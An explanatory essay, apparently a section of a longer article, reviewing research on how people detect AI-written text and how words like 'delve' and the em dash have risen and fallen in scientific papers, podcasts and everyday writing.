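Estimating these ratios requires counts from both human and machine text. The Economist made such a comparison for *How to spot AI writing*, published on 30 July 2026. Its journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of the magazine's own articles and had each model write its own versions without using the web. The human and machine texts together came to 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. Because the magazine has a distinctive style, the journalists also compared the machine texts with articles from CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and with novels from 1950 to 2022.

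Several well-known signs of AI writing were unreliable. The models no longer used "delve", and "tapestry" had become rarer. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers. ChatGPT used the fewest in the study, so a dash had become slight evidence that a person, rather than ChatGPT, had written the text. "Not X but Y", "not only but also" and groups of three were more reliable signs, because ChatGPT and Claude used more of them per 1,000 sentences than people did.

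The other differences are less well known. The models overused "and" more than any other word. They also overused "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", and tended to use nouns such as "expansion" instead of verbs such as "expand". Their sentences were longer, with fewer commas and semicolons and hardly any parentheses.

The comparison's design may explain some of this. The models wrote from summaries, without interviews, and The Economist attributes part of the missing punctuation to the lack of quoted experts. The type of text probably matters too. TechRadar's opinion piece *The days of the em dash being a ChatGPT giveaway are over* mentions "short, punchy sentences" as a possible sign, but the models in this comparison rarely wrote any. An average per 1,000 sentences also doesn't show how many articles contain a feature, which a reader would need to know to judge a single article.

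### Readers who do no better than chance

In most experiments, people asked to identify machine text do little better than chance. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) partly explained why in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and home-rental listings. Some came from real websites and others from language models older than ChatGPT. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each answer whether it was right made almost no difference.

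The participants agreed with each other slightly but significantly more than chance, which suggests that they shared some of the same wrong rules. They were more likely to suspect that AI had written texts with grammatical mistakes, long words or unusual word pairs, all of which were more common in the human texts. They tended to think humans had written texts that mentioned family or used "I", but neither feature was significantly linked to either source.

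A separate group of 1,300 people marked texts that were nonsensical or repetitive, without having to say who had written them. When Jakesch and colleagues classed a text as machine-written if at least one in three of these readers had marked it, they were right 58.8% of the time. Asking people directly about authorship seems to have led them to use worse evidence than they could have found by reading closely.

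Wrong rules also make readers easy to fool. When the researchers selected machine-written texts to match participants' idea of human writing, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the texts people had written.

These models are now old, but several studies from 2026 had similar results. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts, and their scores for human and machine writing hardly differed. They did not reliably identify any of the six models. The study's summary says each participant judged at least five items, which doesn't fit those totals, so the exact figures may be wrong. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which used older models such as GPT-4o, readers correctly identified 58.6% of fake machine-written stories but only 44.6% of truthful ones. They may have taken falsehood as a sign of AI. *Is it Cake or is it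 AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes several studies in which specialists also failed to distinguish human from machine writing, such as surgeons who read application essays and research abstracts.

Popular rules about AI did not help readers of literary translations either. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) examined readers' explanations for their guesses about which version a machine had produced. General beliefs, such as that em dashes are a classic sign or that AI avoids swearing, appeared in 5 of 17 explanations for correct guesses and 5 of 13 for wrong ones. Observations about the text itself were more useful. Readers mentioned poor grammar or sentence flow in 7 of the 17 explanations for correct guesses and 4 of the 13 for wrong ones. With only 30 guesses, these differences are only suggestive.

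### Readers who are usually right

Some readers do much better. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers correctly identified 154 of 160 answers by human specialists and 112 of 160 by chatbots. They labelled chatbot answers as machine-written about 19 times as often as specialists' answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for AI-written survey answers. Automatic checks flagged 80% of the participants the raters suspected, though the checks can be wrong too. The paper suggests that the raters did fairly well mostly because respondents made little effort to hide their use of AI.

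The best evidence about skilled readers comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired freelancers to judge 300 short nonfiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart of similar length with the same title and subtitle. The readers gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a written explanation for every article, and nobody told them which answers were right.

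Four of the readers did not use language models, or did not use them for writing. In the first batch, they flagged 56.7% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones. Five others, who often used models to write or edit, flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and about 4% of the human ones. The likelihood ratio of a "machine" verdict was about 1.1 for the inexperienced readers and 23 for the experienced ones. If one text in five were machine-written, a "machine" verdict from an inexperienced reader would raise the probability that the text was machine-written from 20% to less than 22%, and one from an experienced reader would raise it to about 85%.

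Only the five experienced readers judged the remaining batches. Their majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, a machine text that they took for human. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues instructed OpenAI's o1-Pro to avoid the clues these readers used. The readers still identified all 30 machine articles by majority vote. Among the software detectors in the study, only the commercial program Pangram did about as well.

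The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8% and originality in 23.7%. The inexperienced readers suspected almost any fancy word or neutral tone, while the experienced ones knew particular words that models overused, such as "testament". They also noticed things that rarely appear on popular lists:

- All the experts quoted in an article spoke in the same way.
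- Human journalists kept writing "says", while models switched to "notes" or "explains".
- Invented people had the same few names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

Some of them even treated dashes as a sign of a human writer, shortly before the opposite rule became famous.

Each of the five readers paid attention to different things, so they seldom made the same mistakes, and their vote did better than any one of them. One reader believed that contractions and slang showed a human author, and so recognised only 5 of o1-Pro's 30 ordinary articles as AI-written, and none of the 30 written to avoid the clues. Another wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human articles in the batch with Claude's texts. The readers cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for false accusations, typically because a human journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

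These results are good reason to trust a panel of experienced readers under the test's conditions, but those were favourable. The human articles were professionally edited American journalism, the models dated from 2024, and every text was either wholly human or wholly machine-written, whereas much everyday writing is a mixture. In a small study, *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters could also answer that a text was partly AI. They correctly judged only 5 of 30 purely human texts, calling 12 a mixture and 13 machine-written.

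TechRadar's writer concludes that nobody can reliably tell whether AI was used, which is reasonable advice for someone relying on a dash or a contrast but too sweeping as a claim about all readers. Outside an experiment, it is hard to know which kind of reader is making an accusation. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines suspicions in Amazon book reviews and leaves open whether the reviewers were right. Some of the books are about AI, so their readers may know chatbots well. The accuser's certainty is little help, because the inexperienced readers in Russell's study were almost as confident as the experienced ones, with average ratings of 4.03 and 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5.

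## What happened to the marked words in scientific writing

Scientific papers are the best record of what happened to "delve" and similar words once people knew about them. Databases hold millions of dated papers, many from before ChatGPT, so researchers can compare how often a word appears now with how often it appeared before, without judging whether AI wrote any single paper. By counting words this way, researchers have found that a few of the most notorious ones have almost disappeared again, while hundreds of others are still becoming more common.

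### Measuring excess frequency

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured the excess frequency of words in 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. A word's excess frequency is how much more often it occurs than expected from its earlier trend. Statisticians used the same idea during the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate its toll, by calculating how many more people had died than expected from earlier years.

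For each word, they calculated p, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it. They then projected q, the share they would have expected if language models had never appeared. For 2024 the formula is:

q = p(2022) + 2 × max(p(2022) − p(2021), 0)

If a word became more common between 2021 and 2022, the formula adds the same rise for each of the next two years. A word found in 2% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.5% in 2022 would have an expected share of 3.5% in 2024. If the word became less common, the formula keeps its expected share at the 2022 level, which makes any later excess look smaller. The calculation leaves out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected that year's abstracts.

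Kobak and colleagues compare p and q in two ways. The ratio p/q highlights rare words, and the gap p − q highlights common ones. A rise from 0.1% to 1% of abstracts has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 60% has a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 10 points. In 2024, "delves" had a ratio of 28.0, "underscores" 13.8 and "showcasing" 10.7. Among common words, "potential" had a gap of 5.2 points, "findings" 4.1 and "crucial" 3.7.

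Large ratios also occur without AI. In 2017 "zika" had a ratio of 40.4 because of the epidemic. The year 2024 stood out for the number and kind of words. Kobak and colleagues counted 454 words with a marked excess that year, against 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. The pandemic words were nearly all about the subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the words were matters of style, two thirds of them verbs, and no disease or discovery explains a sudden rise in words like "underscores".

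### From one word to a lower bound

The gap for "potential" can be used to estimate AI use. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so a gap of 5.2 percentage points means that roughly 78,000 more abstracts contained the word than the trend predicted. If language models account for the excess, they processed at least that many abstracts, or 5.2% of the total.

A little algebra shows why this is a minimum. Let a be the share of abstracts that went through a model, and s the share of those that contain the word. The rest contain it at the expected rate q. Then:

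p = (1 − a) × q + a × s, and therefore p − q = a × (s − q)

Since s cannot be more than 1, the gap cannot be larger than a. It is usually much smaller. For example, if processing an abstract raised the chance of finding "potential" in it by 25 percentage points, a gap of 5.2 points would mean that models had processed 21% of abstracts. Nobody knows the value of s, because it depends on which models the authors used and what they asked for. Kobak and colleagues avoid guessing s by reporting only the lower bound.

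They raised the lower bound by combining words. They couldn't add up the gaps for single words, since one abstract may contain several of them, so they counted abstracts with at least one word from a group. The gap was 13.4 points for a group of ten common words, including "across", "additionally" and "crucial", and 13.6 for a separate group of 291 rarer words. They averaged the two to get the published estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024. The team's earlier figure of 10%, in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), covered only the first half of 2024.

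"Delve" adds almost nothing to this total, because few medical abstracts contained it even in 2024. It is even rarer in engineering. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), based on 1.8 million articles, reports a rise from 0.7 to 8.1 occurrences per million words of abstract. Abstracts averaged about 189 words, so the higher rate is about one "delve" in every 650 abstracts. Over the same period, the share of engineering abstracts with at least one word from a longer list of markers rose from 33% to 54%.

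The lower bound was about 5% for authors in Britain and Australia, 20% for those in China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computational papers from China. For *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together it was 7%. Kobak and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of use, because native English speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words.

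The method also can't distinguish words supplied by a model from words that people picked up by reading model output and then used unaided. Kobak and colleagues expect the effect of people picking up these words to be much smaller and slower. If they are wrong, 13.5% is too high as a minimum.

### The position in late 2026

The widest recent survey, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, November 2026), examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The computer science, mathematics and physics papers came from the preprint server arXiv, and the health and life sciences papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of complete papers.

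Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 ordinary English words, whereas earlier studies often started from lists of suspicious words. They counted different forms of a word together, such as "delves" and "delving" under "delve", and fitted each word with a trend line whose slope could change in 2022. After that year, 796 words surged, led by "underscore", "emphasize" and "establish". Another 199 declined, including "good", "show" and "happen". Only 71 rose and then dropped, led by "delve", "realm" and "endeavor". "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

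*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. "Delve" rose from 0.07 occurrences per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell all the way back to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23, ten times its rate before ChatGPT. In 2024, "delve" was nearly as common in papers that never mention language models (0.59) as in those that do (0.76), so papers about chatbots quoting their output don't fully explain the word's peak that year.

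In Bekkerman's data, computer science changed most, both in the words that surged and in those that rose and then fell. Health and life sciences had comparable shifts from higher starting levels, and physics had smaller ones. Mathematics hardly changed, which the researchers attribute to its reliance on formal notation.

The surge appears in both the abstracts and the bodies of papers. In arXiv papers, 20 leading surge words rose from 0.240% of the words in abstracts in 2015 to 0.548% in 2025, an increase of 128%. In the bodies, they rose from 0.110% to 0.254%, an increase of 131%. The words were about twice as common in abstracts in every year, including those before ChatGPT, so this difference reflects what abstracts are for rather than where authors use AI.

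Bekkerman and colleagues conclude that scientific vocabulary as a whole has barely changed. They note that slightly over a thousand words were affected, out of tens of millions of different words in the papers. This comparison understates the change, since most of those millions must be names, technical terms, misprints and bits of notation. Of the ordinary words they tested, 1,066 (7.4%) changed their trend in frequency after 2022, including the common verb "show". Their stronger evidence is that lexical diversity, the proportion of different words in each stretch of 50, did not depart significantly from its earlier trend in any of the five disciplines. But they had only three yearly values from after 2022, so they could have missed a moderate change.

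Other measures changed more. At CHI, the Flesch reading ease score, on which lower means harder, fell from 29.2 in 2022 to 18.6 in 2026, after dropping only 2.9 points between 1982 and 2020. Kosch and colleagues also used a classifier to tell whether a paper came from before or after 2024 using only function words, such as "of", "is" and "across", which don't indicate the topic. Given one paper from each period, the classifier would rank them correctly 86% of the time, compared with 58% when the divide was around 2014.

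*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports longer words and lower readability scores across more than 600,000 preprint abstracts from several fields. Language models are probably not the only cause. The move to longer words at CHI began around 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and Kosch and colleagues think the models sped up a change already under way.

### Why "delve" declined

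The timing of the decline is the main evidence about its cause. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words month by month in the abstracts of almost 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. These abstracts are useful for dating the decline because authors can post them soon after writing. "Delve" and "showcasing" peaked from January to March 2024. From April, they and other well-known marked words, such as "intricate" and "realm", became less common. Two widely read studies had just named several of these words as signs of ChatGPT, and Paul Graham's post about "delve" appeared on 7 April.

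Another team had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have produced a later drop. They think authors heard about the words and quickly changed their abstracts. In support, they note that words they had linked to ChatGPT that spring, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept becoming more common. Their spring paper had 11 citations when they compared the counts, against 87 and 58 for the two studies that named the more notorious words. They add that "significant" is so ordinary that nobody would suspect a text because of it.

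This is a good argument that GPT-4o did not cause the turn in April. It does not rule out an update to an earlier model, or a shift of users from one chatbot to another. It also explains the start of the decline better than its extent. In Bekkerman's yearly figures, "delve" still peaked in 2024 and fell steeply in 2025, by which time many authors had newer models. Bekkerman and colleagues therefore find the pattern consistent with both model updates and public awareness.

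The contrast between "delve" and "significant" also has at least two possible explanations. Authors may have removed only the notorious words, or a laboratory may have trained its model to avoid the words people complained about.

One possible explanation is that **authors edit the words out**, which fits the sudden turn in April 2024 and requires no technical change. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) suggests that authors may have learned from the publicity that these words were bad style, or may have wanted to hide their use of AI. The word counts look the same under either motive.

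"Underscore" doesn't fit this explanation well. It was on several published lists of AI words by 2024, yet its use kept rising. Perhaps few authors knew those lists, while almost everyone had heard about "delve". The dash doesn't fit well either. At CHI, dashes between words rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, after never exceeding 1.41 in any earlier year. If the conference kept to its 2024 schedule, authors submitted the 2026 papers in September 2025, months after the em dash had become notorious. Kosch and colleagues consider the increase real but the finding provisional, since it rests on one year and changes in typesetting may have contributed.

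**Authors prompt differently.** An author can tell the model to leave out certain words. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", the words became less frequent but did not disappear. If other models followed such instructions just as imperfectly, prompting alone would not have fully returned "delve" at CHI to its old level.

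By July 2026, the models that The Economist tested no longer used "delve", so their users no longer had to remove it. Changes to the models therefore very probably explain some of the later decline, but it is unclear whether models had already begun to drop the word in early 2024.

*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) offers indirect evidence for this explanation. Saad and Ting estimated how much more often assisted papers use marker words than unassisted ones, and found that this excess fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026. They attribute the fall to authors adapting, but they calibrated the estimate on 392 papers whose authors had disclosed using a model. These authors had little reason to hide their use of a model, yet their papers also became harder to tell from unassisted ones. This suggests that the models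 changed, or that authors disliked the words as a matter of style. The estimates for the early years are uncertain because only 26 of the disclosed papers date from 2023 and 38 from 2024.

**Different people use AI.** CHI published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026. Many of the 2026 authors must therefore be new, and they may write differently. The marker words did not all fall together, as they would have if authors had generally used AI less. A change of users could explain why "delve" fell while "underscore" rose only if the new users had different models, prompts or editing habits, so this explanation depends on one of the other three.

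The evidence favours authors as the cause of the turn in April 2024 and suggests that newer models did much of the rest. How much each contributed is unknown, because a published abstract shows only the final wording. Four kinds of data would help:

- *Output from dated models.* Researchers could give the same abstracts and the same instruction to each version of the popular models, in order of release. If "delve" fell in published papers while it was still common in the output of the models then in use, authors must have been removing it.
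- *Successive versions of the same paper.* Preprint servers keep earlier versions. A wave of revisions after April 2024 that replaced "delve" and changed little else would be direct evidence of editing.
- *Records of writing sessions.* With authors' consent, a log of the prompt, the model's answer and the final text would separate editing from prompting.
- *The same authors over several years.* Following individuals, and asking which model they used, would remove the effect of newcomers. Kosch and colleagues did not do this and name authorship as the factor they control least.

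Measuring a word's notoriety directly would also help, for instance by counting how often people searched for it together with "ChatGPT" each month. Citation counts are a poor substitute because most people who heard about "delve" never read a paper on it.

### How many papers, and by which words

The best-known marker words have become less common, so a word list that worked for estimating AI use in 2024 may miss most AI-assisted papers in 2026. Kosch and colleagues checked 17 published marker words in CHI papers and found that 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only 6 were still at double their old rate in 2026.

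Gray's full-text estimates, published in December 2025, deliberately leave out words known to have dropped. Gray searched Dimensions, a database covering all fields of research, for papers containing 15 other marker words. To project what 2024 would have looked like without language models, Gray took the fastest yearly growth between 2016 and 2022 and assumed that it continued. "Additionally", for example, had never grown by more than 9% in a year, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The surplus over the projection, as a share of all papers from 2024, depends heavily on the words:

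| A paper counts if it contains | Surplus, full text | Surplus, title and abstract only |
|---|---|---|
| "potential", "significant" or "these" | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| "additionally", "crucial" or "valuable" | 11.2% | 6.3% |
| any two of "invaluable", "methodically", "noteworthy", "pivotal" and "strategically" | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| any two of the eight words in the two rows above | 12.2% | 1.4% |
| "red", "blue" or "yellow" (a check on the method) | 0.6% | 0.0% |

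The formula p − q = a × (s − q) explains most of this. "These" was already in almost 60% of papers in 2023, so q is high and a model can add little. Few papers, even after a model has rewritten them, contain two words as rare as "methodically" and "invaluable", so s is low. The largest surplus comes from words between these extremes. A long text also has more chances to include a given word at least once, which is why Gray finds a larger surplus in full papers even though Bekkerman's surge words are denser in abstracts.

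Estimates based on single words can differ just as much. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) found forms of "underscore" in 3.6% of PubMed Central's open-access papers in 2022 and about 20% in 2024, an increase of roughly 16 points. In Dimensions, "delve" rose from 0.46% to 4.3% of publications, less than 4 points. The minimum estimate of LLM use based on "delve" would be about a quarter of the one based on "underscore", though part of the difference comes from using different databases.

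From these figures and earlier studies, Gray concludes that language models were used in more than 10% of all papers published in 2024. Some other estimates are far higher, mostly because they try to measure the actual share rather than a minimum, which requires an assumption about what assisted text looks like. In *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, Geng and Trotta (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 10,000 real abstracts and measured how the word frequencies changed. In computer science, "is" became 14% rarer and "significant" about twice as common. If "is" had become 7% rarer in published abstracts, that would suggest that about half of them had gone through the model. Applying this method to many words together, they estimated that about 35% of computer science abstracts were in ChatGPT's style by January 2024. The estimate assumes that authors used the same prompt as the test,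 "Revise the following sentences". A prompt that changed the text less would have produced a higher estimate from the same published abstracts.

Saad and Ting used declared papers for this step instead of a simulation. They needed a reference point because a word count alone cannot distinguish a few heavily marked papers from many lightly marked ones. The total rises by 40% if 10% of papers use marker words at five times the normal rate, but also if 40% of papers use them at twice the normal rate. As the excess in each AI-assisted paper shrinks, a method that assumes it is constant will underestimate AI use.

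Allowing for this, they estimate that authors used a language model for 54% of astronomy papers in 2025. The statistical margin is eight points either way, but q is a larger source of uncertainty, since nobody can observe how often astronomers would now write "comprehensive" if chatbots did not exist. Their other assumptions about that background raise the estimate by up to 26 points. The estimate never fell below 36% in any variation they tried, including different calibrations. They also drew a second list of 34 words from astronomy papers, only four of which are on the first list, and it gave a share for 2025 in the same range.

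## How people change their own language: adoption and avoidance

Researchers cannot tell from scientific papers how far people have adopted chatbots' words, because an author can paste in a word without ever making it part of their own vocabulary. To study how people's own language is changing, they need words that did not come from a model, which are easiest to find in unscripted conversation.

### Chatbot words in podcasts

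Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 737,083 hours of English conversation in 824,634 episodes. The study counted an episode only if at least two people took turns speaking and a program classified their speech as unscripted based on its sound. The program was right about 90% of the time on recordings that people had rated.

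The researchers identified the words most typical of ChatGPT by having three early GPT models edit scientific abstracts and comparing how many abstracts contained each word before and after. "Delve" ranked first. When GPT-3.5 edited arXiv abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold.

People may take up a word for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so Yakura and colleagues used a method called synthetic control to estimate how word use would have changed without ChatGPT. For each word, they averaged the use of other words that had followed a similar course over the previous six years, weighting them so that the average tracked the word closely. The estimated effect is the gap between the word's use and this average after ChatGPT's release. They chose comparison words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and excluded the 20 words closest in meaning,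 since someone who takes up "delve" may say "explore" less often, which would exaggerate the gap.

In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The estimates for education (32%) and business (31%) were a little lower and less certain. The share was 9% higher than expected in a sample drawn from all categories, and 7% lower in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly.

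Two checks suggest that the increased use of words ChatGPT favours was not an ordinary trend. Yakura and colleagues applied the same procedure to 100 words for which ChatGPT has no preference, and none departed from its expected trend as sharply as "delve" did. They also tested 28 false release dates, all more than 18 months before ChatGPT's real release, and found no upturn in the favoured words after any of them. The study cannot show which speakers had used ChatGPT, and podcast hosts and their guests are not typical of English speakers.

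Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar shift in a much smaller collection, about 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. They took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 and looked for 34 words associated with AI, 20 of which appeared. Together, these words became about 23% more frequent. Their synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", rose by about 3%, which could be chance.

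The results for single words were mixed. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 occurrences per million words, too few for the rise to be statistically significant. "Align" rose significantly, perhaps because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values. Lex Fridman's interviews also grew longer, going from 21% of the words to 31%, so part of the change may reflect who was talking. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open, partly because many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The larger study accounts better for those earlier trends, since its comparison words had followed them too.

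Both studies support Kobak and colleagues' expectation that people's own habits explain little of the change in papers. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many medical abstracts as expected in 2024, whereas "delve" appeared in less than one and a half times as many podcast episodes. "Underscore" became less common in the science and technology podcasts while it was still becoming more common in papers.

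### An experiment with mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot changes a person's vocabulary, which a study of podcasts cannot show. The 496 participants each played 12 rounds of a guessing game with a chatbot. In each round, the chatbot described one of six pictures, the player guessed which one, and then the player described the correct picture aloud. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", and chose that word at random for each player.

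The players then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the chatbot's choice of words must have caused the difference. When the players later had to choose between the two words for a picture, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 players reported noticing anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

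The effect is about as large as the one researchers have found when people talk to each other, so a chatbot may influence its users just as any other conversation partner would. The experiment provides little evidence about how long the influence lasts, since the final test came only minutes after the game. The players were also describing the new pictures for a future player of the same game, which gave them a reason to reuse words that had already worked. The result may not extend to a word like "delve", which now carries a stigma that "mug" does not.

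People may adopt the length of AI writing as well as its words. Fortune (2025) reported an experiment at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia, in which people wrote listings for Facebook Marketplace. Their listings averaged 33 characters before they saw examples written by ChatGPT and 87 afterwards. Long listings by human sellers might have had the same effect.

### What AI editing does to variety

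Language models have edited much of what people now read. In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. When language models polished or rewrote texts, the main content survived, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and the model.

Variance measures spread around the average in squared units, so a 50% fall means that the typical distance from the average shrank by about 29%, and a 21% fall means that it shrank by about 11%. The texts became more similar in complexity. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), the preprint of the study, reports this for both Reddit posts and arXiv papers, and under several instructions to the model. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, such editing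 could make it harder to find clues in people's language about their identity, personality and mental health.

The comparison shows that readers may be seeing a narrower range of styles, and the guessing game suggests how some of that could pass into their own language. But the comparison is only between a text and its edited version, so it does not show that people who use these tools write more alike without them.

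### Writers who gave up the dash, and writers who refused

Accounts of people avoiding the signs of AI writing are easy to find. McGill student Lia Erisson noticed in 2022 that ChatGPT's long sentences and frequent em dashes resembled Erisson's own. In the McGill Office for Science and Society article, Erisson recalls taking this as a compliment at first and later fearing AI detectors.

*In Defense of the Em Dash* (EETech, 2026) describes using find-and-replace to remove the dashes from a draft, while admitting that the dashes had worked well. *Dine ’n em-dash* describes the same problem from an editor's side. It says that a dash means something different from a comma, yet an editor may feel obliged to replace a good dash with a comma to protect the writer from suspicious readers. Other people have gone further and simplified their sentences, as Farida Adamu did with a thesis, or added mistakes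 on purpose.

Some writers refuse to give up the em dash. Bryan Vance told 99% Invisible that he was a fan of it and would keep using it. Newser's *AI Is Stealing Our Em Dashes* summarises a piece by the essayist Shackell, who was torn because the dash suits a mind that works "in fits and starts".

Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already*, reports that for a year people said the dashes in Miranda's posts sounded like AI. Miranda learned to use them from William Zinsser's guide *On Writing Well*, long before ChatGPT, and argues that readers should compare a text with the same writer's earlier work. This is sound advice, because if a writer has always used many dashes, another one is hardly evidence of AI, however many the average writer uses.

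These accounts prove that some people avoid the supposed signs of AI writing and explain some of their motives, but they cannot show how common this is. People who publish essays about punctuation care more about it than most, and people who have never heard that dashes are suspicious have no reason to write about them.

### The search for better evidence

In September 2026, Gregory Druck of Graphite, who counted dashes in model output, called the evidence for avoidance anecdotal. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a University of Amsterdam master's thesis in logic, Mezeklieva (2026) had also found little evidence beyond anecdotes and observational word counts.

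In the podcasts, use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. In the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, it was 15% below that level in science and technology podcasts, 30% below in business podcasts and 35% below in the sample from all categories. If people were just encountering the word less often, their use of it should have returned to the old level. The fall below that level suggests that speakers were avoiding it.

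Changes in the models offer another explanation. When GPT-5 edits arXiv abstracts, it removes "delve" more often than it adds it, so people may now see the word less often than they did before ChatGPT. But in the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release, Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in words that ChatGPT used less than people did, which suggests that people do not quickly drop a word just because it is rare in machine text.

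The size of the fall is uncertain. For the sample from all categories, the confidence interval runs from 7% to 57%, and the estimate assumes that the comparison words would still have tracked "delve" more than three years after the release. This is reasonable evidence that speakers avoid one notorious word, but speech data can't show whether people avoid the em dash, because punctuation isn't audible.

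Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested what writers do when they expect their work to be checked for AI use. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with access to a chatbot, and 12 of them saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their writing. The warned writers exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot and spent about two minutes longer on each piece. Most people in both groups still pasted in one of the chatbot's answers almost word for word, and there was no clear difference between the groups in measures such as sentence length and the use of contractions.

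A separate group of 251 judges compared the pieces in pairs, without knowing that all the writers had access to a chatbot. When asked which piece a human had written, they chose the warned writer's 54.1% of the time. Excluding the two pieces by a warned writer who ignored the chatbot lowers the figure to 52.1%, which could be due to chance. Tabach did not count dashes or marked words. Because every writer had access to a chatbot, the experiment did not test how a warning changes the way people write on their own.

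Mezeklieva asked each participant to edit a news article so that it seemed more human than the output of a simulated language model, which had supposedly learned from previous participants' edits. The edited article then went to the next participant. In every planned round, participants found changes that they thought helped. Vocabulary became steadily less varied, but sentence structure hardly changed, and errors increased only slightly, in the early rounds. People can evidently avoid a machine style when asked to, though their vocabulary narrows. The experiment did not measure how often they do so unasked.

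### Why counting dashes does not settle it

If many people were giving up the em dash, one might expect it to become rarer. Instead, it has become more common in every large recent collection:

| Collection | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490,000 English web pages, dashes per 10,000 words | 5.8 (early 2023) | 11.2 (early 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| Medical preprints with a dash in the discussion section | 4.2% (before ChatGPT) | 20.9% (early 2026) | *Em-ergence of the em-dash* |

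In *AI-Generated Substacks?*, Brewster (2026) found an even steeper rise in em dash use across 1,276 essays from 143 newsletters. The rate rose from about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in early 2026.

None of these collections separates the texts that people wrote alone from those that a model helped with. Let a be the share of text that comes from models, h the rate of dashes in unaided human text and m the rate in machine text. The overall rate is then:

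overall rate = (1 − a) × h + a × m

Suppose people used one dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT, then cut this to 0.5 while models that use ten came to write 40% of the text. The overall rate would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 10, or 4.3, more than four times the original rate, even though people had halved their own use. The real increases therefore don't rule out avoidance. They show that many dashes reach publication despite the dash's reputation, either because people leave in the ones that models write or because they have begun to use more themselves.

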